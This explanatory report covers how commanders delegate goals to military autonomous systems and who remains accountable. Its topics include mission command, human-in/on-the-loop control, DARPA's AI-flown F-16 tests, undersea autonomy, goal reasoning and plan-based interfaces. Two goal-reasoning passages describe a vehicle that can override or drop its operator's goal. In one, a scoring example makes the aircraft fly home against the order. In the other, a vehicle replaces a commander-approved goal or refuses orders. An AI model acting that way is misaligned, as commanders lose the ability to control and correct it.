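# Delegating mission goals to autonomous military systems, and who answers for the results

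## What does it mean to give a military machine a goal?

Military autonomous systems are vehicles, weapons and computer programs that carry out part of a mission without a person directing each action. Armed forces use them in the air, on land and at sea for tasks from navigation and surveillance to shooting down incoming missiles. For most of these machines' history, people have told them what to do by moving a control or entering a list of positions. Engineers and officers now also want to give them goals and let software choose part of the method. Delegation means giving a subordinate, human or machine, a goal or task together with authority to choose some of the means. It raises practical problems of communication and supervision, as well as the question of who answers for the result when the chosen means turn out badly.

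### Steering, tasks and goals

A pilot on the ground can steer a reconnaissance aircraft about the size of the American MQ-9 Reaper by moving a stick, with a radio link carrying each movement to the aircraft. The pilot can instead give the aircraft a task, such as flying to four points at a set height and then circling the last one. The autopilot then works the controls while the pilot watches. A commander could also give the aircraft a goal, such as finding the trucks that crossed a river last night and keeping them in view until morning, without specifying a route, height or search pattern.

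*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a review by the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, reported that American pilots still flew most of their remotely piloted aircraft by hand, by setting waypoints, or through a flight management computer. A year earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine had described the Predator and Reaper family as a step toward fully autonomous systems.

A mission goal is a result that a commander wants, as distinct from the actions that produce it. Short-term goals last seconds to minutes, such as keeping the lead truck in the centre of the picture. Long-term goals last hours to weeks, such as establishing where the trucks go each night. Tasks and goals differ in degree, since even a waypoint is a small result, and the autopilot picks the rudder movements that reach it. The larger the goal, the more the person leaves open. If cloud covers the last waypoint, an aircraft with a task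 keeps circling above the cloud until the pilot notices, while an aircraft with a goal has to descend, move or wait. The commander may never have weighed the noise, fuel use or exposure to fire that each choice involves.

The Air Force's chief scientist described autonomy in similarly open-ended terms, as the successful execution of "very high-level mission-oriented commands" in circumstances that nobody fully anticipated, much as people manage when they have enough independence and authority. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". A commander who gives a machine a goal therefore relies on limits that designers built into its software, perhaps years earlier and with other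 missions in mind.

### How commanders delegate to people

Armed forces have long given goals to human subordinates. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by "a properly designated ..." over forces to accomplish a mission. Commanders therefore hold authority by appointment, receiving it from above and passing part of it down the chain of command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Australian doctrine to distinguish command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what other organisations do, and it centres on carrying out orders.

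Under mission command, leaders state the result they want and let subordinates decide how to reach it. The Prussian army developed this approach in the nineteenth century under the name *Auftragstaktik*. Mark McCallum, writing in 2019 for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, traces it to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon. NATO has since made it its overarching philosophy of command, though Hepworth and colleagues stress how differently Western armies practise it. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, the head of its training and doctrine command, conceded that many in the service found the idea "confusing or insincere". The announcement also lists the seven principles on which the Army rebuilt the doctrine: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk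 acceptance.

In the Australian version, commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when orders no longer fit. The American version, reproduced in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), leaves out only the method. It is also meant to let subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

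An example shows what the statement adds to an order. A lieutenant receives an order to seize a bridge by dawn. The intent behind it is to get the brigade over the river before enemy reserves arrive. If the enemy blows up the bridge at midnight, a lieutenant who knows only the order has nothing left to do, while one who knows the intent starts looking for a ford. The arrangement also survives a dead radio, which is one reason that armies value it, and jammed radio links are likewise a reason for wanting aircraft that can pursue a goal alone. (Whether a machine can make use of an intent as a lieutenant does is a separate and disputed matter.)

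A commander who delegates authority remains accountable for what follows, having chosen the subordinate, set the limits and supplied the resources. If accountability passed to the subordinate along with the authority, every officer could shed it by giving an order, and the lowest soldier in the chain would answer for everything, including decisions that nobody at that rank could have made. In American practice, a commander must answer for both the proper use of delegated authority and the outcome of the mission. Delegation also makes the subordinate accountable to the commander.

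Answering for acts one did not commit is a heavy burden. McCallum argues that senior leaders accept it only because they trust a system of governance. In his account, that system must ensure that written procedures match higher instructions, that people follow the procedures, and that the whole produces the intended effects. It includes recruitment standards, training and regular tests of competence. He holds that trust in a subordinate rarely rests on personal acquaintance alone, and that an army that wants to trust machines in the same way would have to build equivalent checks.

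### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Three terms need fixed meanings here because military writers do not always distinguish between them. Hepworth and colleagues, for instance, describe mission command as delegating responsibility, although the commander also keeps it.

- **Responsibility** is having a duty for an outcome, or being the person to whom it can fairly be attributed.
- **Accountability** is being required to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences.
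- **Liability** is a legal duty to accept punishment or pay compensation.

In small organisations one person often carries all of these, which is why everyday speech treats the words as synonyms. But suppose a technician skips a check and loads an old terrain map into the reconnaissance aircraft, which then flies into a farmer's barn. The technician is responsible, in the sense that the crash can fairly be attributed to the skipped check. The squadron commander, who had ordered the check and was asleep at the time, must explain the loss to a superior and may lose the post. The state pays for the barn. Now suppose the map was correct, everybody followed the procedures, and software chose the route that led to the crash while pursuing a goal. The commander still has to explain the loss and the state may still have to pay, but it is much harder to name a person to whom the crash can fairly be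 attributed.

### Supervisory control and the loop

In supervisory control, a person sets tasks for automated vehicles, monitors them and intervenes when needed. This falls between steering an aircraft and leaving it alone. The idea dates from the 1960s, and researchers applied it to undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and robots could not yet work alone, so engineers looked for a way to combine human and computer control, with the computer taking charge for short periods under restricted conditions.

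A manipulator arm built at MIT late in that decade illustrates this. To make it unscrew a nut, an operator recorded a short program: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program went back to turning. Otherwise, it ended. The operator could then start the whole sequence with one button and take control at any time by pulling on the control stick. The machine determined how many turns to make, using a test that a person had written. A badly chosen force threshold would have made it turn for ever or stop too soon.

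Military writers usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human *in* the loop, the action waits until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, which the Air Force also calls supervisory control, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the function is running. The Air Force's example of this last condition is the collision-avoidance system on the F-16, a piloted fighter. The system detects an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

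Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a person who is formally supervising but has lost track of what the automation is doing, and is therefore slow to notice and diagnose a fault. Someone can be formally on the loop and out of it in this sense. The labels also leave out how much time and information the person has. An operator is on the loop whether they have four seconds or ten minutes to object to an attack.

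### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried to make such descriptions more precise by ranking them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the ten-level scale that most later ones imitate. At the bottom, the human does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the human approves. Higher still, it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time, or acts first and reports afterwards. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the human.

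A single scale of this kind combines activities that engineers can automate separately. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can choose a high or low level of automation for each stage. A camera system might gather and sort images without human help but leave every choice to an analyst. They also warn that automation replaces some human work and changes the work that remains. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

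The trouble gets worse when somebody assigns one level to a whole vehicle. The Air Force has its own ladder of common levels, and an armed version of the reconnaissance aircraft could occupy several of its rungs during a single flight:

| Function | Who does what | Air Force's name for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a set route | The pilot enters waypoints; the autopilot flies between them | Implementation aiding |
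| Avoiding a storm | Software picks a new route and takes it; the pilot can overrule it | Supervisory control |
| Searching for trucks | Software ranks likely images; an analyst chooses | Decision aiding |
| Returning after the radio link fails | The aircraft flies home; nobody can intervene | Full autonomy |
| Attacking a truck | The pilot selects the target and fires; the missile follows it | Implementation aiding |

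Calling this aircraft "semi-autonomous" would be accurate but nearly useless. After a wrongful attack, an investigator needs to know how people and software divided the work of searching for and choosing the target, and the storm-avoidance software is irrelevant to that.

The Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. Its members objected that a system can be at more than one level at once, that the division of work shifts between phases of a mission, and that levels lead designers to focus on the computer instead of how the computer and its operator work together. Three years later the Air Force kept the levels but applied them function by function, which meets the first two objections. It does not fully meet the third, because a correct level for every function still does not show whether one tired operator can supervise them all at the same time.

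### Autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons

Most uncrewed aircraft are not autonomous weapons, though public argument often treats them all as if they were. Remote control and autonomy are independent properties. In the F-16 example, the pilot may be on the ground or on board, and in either case software may run few functions or many.

The U.S. Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) essentially defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Hepworth and colleagues find this the most commonly cited definition, although none is universally accepted. Under it, a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

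Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous under that distinction depends on how the operator describes the target. A weapon sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific group. If the instruction is to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group and the weapon has to find and pick the individual tanks.

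The definition may cover a crude device with a sensor and an explosive charge, but it excludes an unarmed aircraft that plans its own route and searches for a week, however sophisticated its software. This distinction helps decide which rules apply, but autonomous search can still lead to harm because people may fire based on its results.

### Older automated weapons

Militaries have delegated the decision to attack in limited ways for about four decades. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (March 2026), Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider that roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships. When too many missiles approach for the crew to handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun picks out and hits the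 incoming missiles by itself. In effect, the crew gives the gun a short-term goal, to stop whatever is about to hit the ship, but still decides when the gun may pursue it.

Horowitz's other example is the radar-homing missile. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar lies ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, all without human supervision. Horowitz points out that the radar might be on top of a school. The Pentagon still classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it turns on. The classification therefore depends partly on what the pilot knows and does. An identical missile fired into an area with several unknown radars could hit one that nobody had chosen.

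These weapons are evidence against the claim that delegating an attack to a machine is unprecedented. They are weaker evidence that newer delegation is more of the same, because their designers kept the goals narrow. A Phalanx, for example, deals with objects flying at one ship, over a very short time. Automation in older weapons has still gone wrong. The Defense Science Board linked more autonomous platforms to friendly-fire deaths, and cited a study of the lessons of the Patriot air-defence missile in the second Gulf War. Horowitz describes a newer possibility, a munition that flies to an area and compares images with a trained model until it finds a Russian tank. Its operator may know the area and the type of target, but not which vehicle the munition will strike, or when.

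## How can short-term and long-term goals be divided between people and machines?

Most missions have goals on several timescales at once. The reconnaissance aircraft must stay in the air from second to second, reach the right valley within the hour, and keep the trucks in view until morning. A commander who delegates the mission must decide which of these goals to give to software and which to leave to a person. That decision depends largely on which goals are needed to achieve the others.

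### Nested control loops

A control loop repeatedly measures something, compares it with a desired value and corrects the difference. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) as several such loops, one inside another. The time scales below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large reconnaissance aircraft.

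| Loop | What happens in it | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Keeping the aircraft stable, at the right height, speed and heading | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Navigation | Following a route, arriving on time, avoiding threats and no-fly zones | Minutes to an hour |
| Mission and payload management | Choosing what to look at, interpreting it, changing the plan | Hours to weeks |

A choice in the outermost loop, such as watching a crossroads, becomes a route in the navigation loop and a series of rudder movements in the motion loop. Failures spread from the inner loops outward. An aircraft that has stalled cannot follow a route, and an aircraft in the wrong valley cannot watch the crossroads, however good its mission software. The motion loop also has the shortest deadlines, so an operator who flies by hand has to deal with it first and has little attention left for the other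 loops. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who got these priorities wrong. They also include a separate loop for the health of the aircraft's systems, which a busy operator checks only occasionally.

Engineers automated the short-term goals first. The National Academies' *Control Technologies*, which drew on a 1997 workshop, found that automatic control was best established in the inner loop, where aircraft could already hold a heading, land and fly to waypoints. The layer above sequences the phases of a flight and handles faults. For this layer, experts worked out the response to each contingency in advance, and programmers coded the responses as if-then rules. People did most of the mission planning, largely from experience, and the committee thought a revolution in mission planning was unlikely within two decades. Designers also tended to put the lower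 layers on board the vehicle and at least part of mission management elsewhere. As a result, an aircraft that loses its radio link can usually still fly, but it tends to be cut off from whoever manages its long-term goal.

### The Defense Science Board's framework

The loops show which goals depend on which, but not whether a person or a machine should hold each one. In 2012, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to drop levels of autonomy and proposed a framework to replace them. Under this framework, designers examine a system in terms of echelon, mission phase and trade-offs.

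At the lowest echelon, or level of command, an operator handles one vehicle's movement, sensors and communications. A section leader plans, replans and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. For every function at every echelon, designers have to specify whether a person, a computer or both will perform it. People don't necessarily take the larger goals and machines the smaller ones, since software can help with a long-term goal at headquarters while a person steers a small drone by hand in the field. The Board observed that staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, and thought optimisation software was well suited to that job.

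Under the mission-phase view, the division between people and machines is decided separately for a mission's start, main part and end. The Board suggested that automating take-off and landing could save 30 percent of the Predator's operating cost. It also found that most work on autonomy had gone into the uneventful middle of missions, such as flying a planned route, although software could also help when new targets, bad weather or damage forced a change of plan.

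The framework's last part lists five trade-offs that extra autonomy can upset, two of which directly concern the time span of goals. An efficient planning program saves computing time by assuming that the situation has changed little, so it may keep following a plan that no longer makes sense. The Board calls the trade-off between short-term and long-term goals "responsibility." In its view, sound delegation lets people think about the mission instead of the vehicle. Warning signs of poor delegation include avoidable friendly-fire harm, failures that investigators attribute to human error, and units that shift risk or blame onto one another.

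This checklist is useful because it forces designers to make choices that they otherwise make without noticing. But it gives no method for weighing a short-term gain against a long-term loss, and the Board presented it only as a starting point. Ten years later, Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) still complained in *Beyond Pixie Dust* that pilots and engineers lacked a common way to discuss autonomy. Their alternative, based on how combat pilots think, separates core functions (flying and navigating), mission functions (sensors, weapons and tactics) and teaming functions (working with other aircraft), and brings back five levels of autonomy within each. Teaming is a substantive addition because loops drawn for a single aircraft leave out what nearby aircraft are doing.

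### A person sets the strategy and software flies the fight

One way to divide the work is to leave the long-term goal with a person and the short-term ones with software. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, designed a programme to do this. According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*, a human may develop the strategy for an engagement, rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the autonomous system handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. The programme aimed to turn pilots from operators of one aircraft into commanders who entrust parts of a battle to uncrewed ones (DARPA, 2019). DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars and chose them for the programme largely to build pilots' confidence in autonomous systems. The division of tasks is less clear than the design implies. Timothy Grayson, who ran the responsible DARPA office, told a 2021 conference that the boundary between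 human and computer tasks was "not necessarily a sharp line", as MeriTalk reported.

Speed is the strongest reason to give short-term goals to the machine. In DARPA tests, AI software flew a fighter within 2,000 feet of another at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, which is too little time for a person to approve a turn.

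The programme began in simulators, where one AI agent beat a human pilot in all five of their matches. However, The Washington Times (2024) noted that the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Its goal was therefore only to win, whereas a human pilot in training must also avoid endangering either aircraft.

In December 2022 the developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it several times over a few days (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). By September 2023 there had been 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers often rewrote the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. That September the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then moving to offensive ones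 and finally nose-to-nose passes. Two safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights, according to DefenseMirror's *DARPA Announces First-Ever AI-Controlled F-16 In-Air Combat Tests*. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say which side won. About two dozen similar flights had followed by May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 DARPA and the Air Force flew AI software in a standard F-16, having automated its flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software.

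Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A flew, presented the tests as proof that "non-deterministic" AI, whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict, can operate safely in aerospace. The tests are good evidence that it can do so on a test range with two people on board watching it. They also show that software can pursue a goal lasting seconds to minutes in difficult flying. They are weaker evidence for the other half of DARPA's design, in which a busy commander sets goals for several aircraft and lets them fight, because nobody there can give any one aircraft a safety pilot's undivided attention.

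The U.S. Air Force plans the same division of goals for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Two prototypes made their first flights in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The flights showed that both aircraft could take off, fly and land. Anduril also claimed that its jet had flown semi-autonomously from the outset, with software working the controls and throttle and nobody steering from the ground. Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns only the motion and navigation loops. To demonstrate delegated combat goals, a pilot already busy flying a fighter would have to give the jet a goal and see how it performed when circumstances changed.

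### A machine alone with a long goal

People often cannot keep control of an undersea vehicle's long-term goal, even if everyone would prefer it. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so the vehicle usually has to surface to exchange messages with its operators. In a 2016 study, the Defense Science Board listed intermittent communications, danger and long endurance among the conditions in which autonomy is most valuable. A long undersea mission may combine all three.

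The Board's earlier report described several remedies for a lost link. Engineers can set up relay stations, use other vehicles or even soldiers as relays, or give the vehicle enough on-board autonomy to manage without a link. When the vehicle is far from friendly forces, on-board autonomy may be the only remedy available.

When a commander sets a long-term goal and a machine chooses how to pursue it, the interval between reports determines how long a bad choice can go uncorrected. Suppose a vehicle spends three weeks surveying a strait for mines and surfaces every 48 hours to report. Just after one report, a fishing fleet spreads its nets across the survey area. The vehicle can wait, go around or survey another part of the strait, and the commander will not learn which it chose, or be able to correct it, for two days. Reporting every 24 hours would halve that delay but double the number of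 surfacings, from about ten to about twenty, and each surfacing gives an enemy a chance to spot the vehicle.

The inner loops also matter more here because nobody is watching them. In 2012 the Board found that undersea vehicles still navigated mainly by sonar, speed measurements from shifts in reflected sound, and prior knowledge, and that they had difficulty avoiding obstacles. The vehicles with the strongest case for being given long-term goals were therefore rather poor at detecting when something had gone wrong.

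### Goals that change hands

A fixed division suits a mission that goes to plan. For other missions, designers can let a goal pass between person and machine when a specified event occurs. The Defense Science Board expected people and software to exchange the initiative in this way as situations developed. Autonomy COI (2015), a Pentagon research group, described the idea to industry as "dynamic redistribution of responsibility". The word "responsibility" is imprecise here, because the work of pursuing a goal changes hands while the commander remains accountable throughout.

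Some aircraft can already act to protect themselves without waiting for a person's command. Examples include the F-16's collision-avoidance system and the routine that sends an uncrewed aircraft home when it loses its communications link. In research systems, the controller can also check conditions such as fuel before the vehicle pursues an order, and switch to a safety routine, such as landing or returning to refuel, if a check fails. This is sensible on a training flight, but in war the safety routine may put the wrong goal first, because a commander may prefer to lose the aircraft if it can keep watching a group of trucks for another twenty minutes.

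Handovers can also leave nobody pursuing a goal. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft loses its link while an analyst on the ground is tracking the trucks. Its software takes over the tracking for up to half an hour, after which the aircraft must return home. The link returns after 29 minutes. If the software stops tracking because a person is available again, but the analyst assumes it is still tracking, the trucks get away even though the link is working. To prevent this, both sides must detect the event that triggers the handover, and the old holder must keep pursuing the goal until the new holder confirms the handover.

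The timing of handovers is harder to get right. Software usually hands a goal back when it can no longer manage it, which is when the situation is most difficult and the person taking over knows least about what has just happened. Returning control earlier, for example when fuel or image quality first starts to fall, gives the person time to catch up but interrupts them more often.

### Vehicles that revise their own goals

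In all of these arrangements, somebody sets the goals beforehand. In goal reasoning, a branch of AI research, a vehicle may add, drop or change goals during a mission. If a road is blocked, an ordinary planning program looks for another route to the same place, while a goal-reasoning program can drop the destination if going there no longer makes sense.

In one model, goal-driven autonomy, the software repeats four steps. It compares what it observes with what its plan predicted. If the two differ, it generates possible explanations, proposes goals that would suit those explanations, and chooses which goals to pursue, which may mean dropping an old one. If the plan predicts three trucks on a road and the reconnaissance aircraft detects two, the software might infer that one has turned into a forest or broken down. It could then propose searching the forest, going back along the road or staying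 with the two trucks.

The last step needs a way of ranking goals. Early systems used rules that engineers wrote by hand, which fail in situations that the engineers did not foresee. A later system instead gives the vehicle a few general drives, such as achieving its operator's goals, conserving resources and exploring. Each drive has an urgency, which changes during the mission, and each possible goal has a fitness, which measures how well the plan for it would serve that drive:

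score of a goal = sum over all drives of (urgency of the drive × fitness of the goal for that drive)

In a simulated Mars-rover task, this method did about as well as the hand-written rules. It treats a commander's order as one term in a sum, with a weight that changes during the flight. In an invented example that leaves out exploration, the urgency of obeying the operator is 0.5 and that of saving fuel is 0.8. Watching the trucks serves the operator fully (1.0) and fuel poorly (0.2), so it scores 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. Flying home does nothing for the operator and scores 0.9 on fuel, which gives 0.72, so the aircraft goes home. The urgency of obeying rises as time passes without the vehicle achieving an operator's goal. If it reaches 0.6, watching scores 0.76 and the aircraft stays.

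The other main model, goal refinement, keeps a goal tied to explicit constraints. The software formulates a goal, selects it, generates several plans for it, commits to one and carries it out, adding detail at each stage. If progress falls outside set bounds, the software can adjust the plan, make a new one, postpone the goal or drop it. In one simulated disaster, two vehicles had to search an airport and two office buildings for a local official, and the software measured progress by how much of the search pattern remained. A supervisor can follow a single number like this and see why the software made a change. Engineers can also generate the vehicles' controllers from a formal specification, which guarantees, for example, that a vehicle performs a certain behaviour only in a permitted area. The guarantee depends on the sensors, because if they give the wrong position, a vehicle can leave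 the area while its software satisfies every rule.

Something similar happened during tests of goal-driven autonomy on a real undersea vehicle. At one point, the low-level software failed to estimate the vehicle's motion. The vehicle strayed well off course, and the software that reasoned about goals received no report of this. Being able to choose better goals did not help, because the error was in an inner loop.

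Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, see goal reasoning as a basis for mission command of machines. A commander would state an intent and the machine would reply with a plan, so one person could supervise more vehicles than by approving each action. They also regard the ability to refuse a goal as an important condition of trust, for instance when a vehicle has information that the commander lacks and the action would be illegal. Human subordinates also have a duty to refuse illegal orders. However, faulty sensor data could cause a vehicle with this ability to refuse a lawful order.

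Letting a vehicle change its own goal adds risk because the commander's approval covered only the original one. A commander who approves a search of one valley has considered the people living there, the enemy's defences and the friendly troops nearby. If the vehicle decides to search the next valley instead, nobody has considered these for the new place. A reasonable limit is to let the vehicle propose any goal but adopt only those within bounds the commander has set, and to have it take a named safe action when it cannot ask the commander.

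### Who should decide to chase?

A patrol shows how a sensible short-term choice can damage a long-term goal. A commander wants two aircraft over a strait from six in the evening until six in the morning. Four aircraft are available, each with enough fuel for six hours on station plus the flights out and back. One pair covers the strait until midnight and the other covers it until morning. Together they provide 4 × 6 = 24 aircraft-hours, exactly what the commander needs.

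At eight o'clock the first pair detects an unidentified fast boat heading out to sea. Both aircraft chase it for 90 minutes, burning fuel at twice the patrol rate. The chase takes 2 × 1.5 = 3 aircraft-hours away from the patrol. Each aircraft uses three hours' worth of patrol fuel during the chase, so it must return 90 minutes early, which takes away another 3. The commander is left with 18 aircraft-hours, a quarter less than planned.

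No aircraft patrol the strait from eight until half past nine, or from half past ten until midnight. The second pair could take off early to fill the later gap, but it would then run out of fuel at half past four in the morning. Using the extra fuel leaves a gap in coverage that can be moved to another part of the night but not shortened. This is easy to overlook during the chase, because the map shows that the aircraft are away but not that they will have to leave early.

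Two aircraft chasing the boat for 1.5 hours, at twice the fuel burn of normal patrol, would use up 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 aircraft-hours of patrol. On-board software could calculate this before the aircraft turned toward the boat, but not whether the boat was worth six aircraft-hours, because that depends on why the commander wanted the strait watched. The chase may be the best use of the night if the purpose was to catch smugglers, but if it was to protect a convoy due at eleven, the chase leaves the convoy without cover. An enemy who has noticed that the aircraft chase fast boats can also send one as a decoy.

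The person who holds the long-term goal should therefore decide whether to chase. The boat may be gone before that person answers, but a budget of flying time would deal with much of this problem. The commander could let the aircraft use up to one aircraft-hour on a chase without asking. That is enough for both to follow the boat for 15 minutes and fly back, or for one to follow it for half an hour and fly back while the other stays over the strait. Beyond that, they would need permission. The commander would also have to decide before take-off whether the aircraft should turn back and perhaps lose the boat, or carry on and leave the strait unguarded, if the radio was jammed when the budget ran out.

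## How does a commander tell a machine what is wanted?

A flying-time budget limits how long an aircraft may spend on a chase, but it does not convey the purpose of the patrol. A human crew would learn that purpose from the briefing, from training and from knowing the commander. For a machine, somebody has to put the purpose into a form that software can process, and each available form leaves something out.

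### Five ways to delegate

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller, an American researcher who designs interfaces for automated systems, distinguishes five ways a supervisor can instruct a subordinate, human or machine, and attaches a different duty to each. The military examples here are invented.

| Method | Example | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the trucks that crossed the river and keep them in view | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
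| Full or partial plan | Fly to the river, search the east bank, then follow the road north | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
| Negative constraint | Do not fly over the town | Avoid it if possible; report if not |
| Positive constraint | Pass over the bridge before midnight | Do it if possible; report if not |
| Policy | Keeping the trucks in view matters more than saving fuel | Get the best result by the stated priorities |

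A commander can give an aircraft a plan, such as flying north to find a group of trucks, or a goal, such as following the trucks wherever they go. If the trucks turn south, the aircraft with the plan still flies north and has done what the commander asked, while the aircraft with the goal follows them. The commander risks being wrong about the plan in the first case and having the machine choose bad means in the second.

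Commanders rarely give a goal alone, because it would permit "any available means", which is alarming in a military order. They usually add constraints, and Miller intends the methods to be used together. But a list of prohibitions covers only what somebody thought of in advance. The words "if possible" are also a problem, because they let a subordinate breach a constraint as long as it reports the breach. That may be acceptable for a preferred altitude, but if the constraint is a ban on attacking a hospital, a commander would want the machine to abandon the mission instead. The software therefore has to distinguish firm limits from preferences.

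Miller adds that the supervisor must know the subordinate's limits and that the two must share a language. He also concedes that delegating to a badly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### From a called play to a checked plan

One way to get a shared language is to agree on plans beforehand. A play is a named plan template that an operator can call and adjust, as a sports team does. In 2002, it reportedly took four or five people to control each American drone in flight over Afghanistan, and DARPA wanted one person to control five or more combat aircraft. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) proposed that this person call plays, and described a prototype called Playbook.

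The prototype depends on a tree of tasks that the operator and the planning software both use. "Ground attack", for instance, branches into flying in, attacking the target and flying out, with an optional branch for suppressing air defences. If the plan includes that branch, it must use artillery, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The tree records roughly what trained pilots would take from the words "ground attack" at a briefing. A mission to deny the enemy the use of an airfield goes through these steps:

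1. The operator picks "airfield denial" from a menu of three plays.
2. The operator supplies the details that this play requires, by marking a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.
3. The operator adds as much further detail as time and trust suggest, such as which aircraft to use or whether they should fly in formation.
4. Planning software checks whether the unfinished plan can still achieve the task with the fuel, time and aircraft available. It can grey out any option that earlier choices have made impossible.
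5. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the software fills in the rest without changing the operator's choices. If no workable plan exists, for instance because the target is beyond fuel range, it reports the reason.
6. The operator accepts or changes the result, and a separate program carries it out, making small adjustments from moment to moment.

In the quickest case, five selections produce a workable plan for several aircraft. By design, the plan leaves open details that nobody can usefully decide the day before, such as setting an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular fraction of a second.

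Plays also suit orders given in flight. A fighter pilot could call "reconnoitre", name an area and go back to flying. The uncrewed aircraft could then take any route at any speed, so a pilot who cares about the route has to spend time specifying it. Miller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how quickly an operator can delegate and how precisely the operator can command.

The check in the fourth step covers only feasibility. The software can determine that the aircraft have enough fuel to reach the airfield, but not that the enemy abandoned the airfield last week or that there is a clinic beside the runway, unless somebody has entered those facts. This is a good reason to have the operator designate the target, as Miller and colleagues did, even where the planning software might have been able to do so.

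Despite its purpose, the prototype could not accept a goal on its own. It took plans and positive constraints, so an operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not just ask for the airfield to be out of use. If a storm had already flooded the runway, the aircraft would still attack it. Miller thought a slight change to the task tree would allow goals as well. He acknowledged that his group had not yet rigorously tested whether the interface improved performance, and that experiments with operators were only beginning.

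### Missions written in logic

A play works only if everyone attaches the same meaning to its name. In *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013) of Linköping University in Sweden tried to guarantee this by giving every mission a mathematical meaning, which also allows software to check parts of the mission before take-off. They objected to the usual practice of building missions from lists of waypoints, which was slow, prone to error and hard to verify. They put a prototype of their framework on the laboratory's aircraft, including a 95-kilogram helicopter and a quadrotor weighing at most 1.4 kilograms.

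In the framework, a task has three parts:

task = ⟨plan, goal, constraints⟩

If the operator states a goal and leaves the plan empty, the aircraft has to work out its own actions, whereas a plan with a single action gives the aircraft almost no freedom. Most missions fall in between. For example, an operator might ask the aircraft to scan an area from a height of 30 to 50 metres and let it land afterwards at either of two bases. The three parts of the formula cover goals, plans and both kinds of constraint, but there is no separate place for priorities.

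Doherty and colleagues treat delegation as a request that the recipient may refuse. The delegator must have the goal, believe that the recipient can do the task, and depend on the recipient for it. The recipient must refuse unless it also believes that it can do the task within the constraints, in which case it may accept and is then committed. "Believe" is a technical term, which for an aircraft means a calculation about fuel, time and equipment. The aircraft's software can often do this calculation better than an operator who does not know exactly how the aircraft performs.

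The framework represents missions in Temporal Action Logic, a formal language for describing what is true at a given time and how actions change it. For example, it defines flying to a point by the fuel required at the start, the aircraft's new position and reduced fuel at the end, and the minimum and maximum flight time. Operators can combine such actions in sequence, in parallel, in loops or under conditions.

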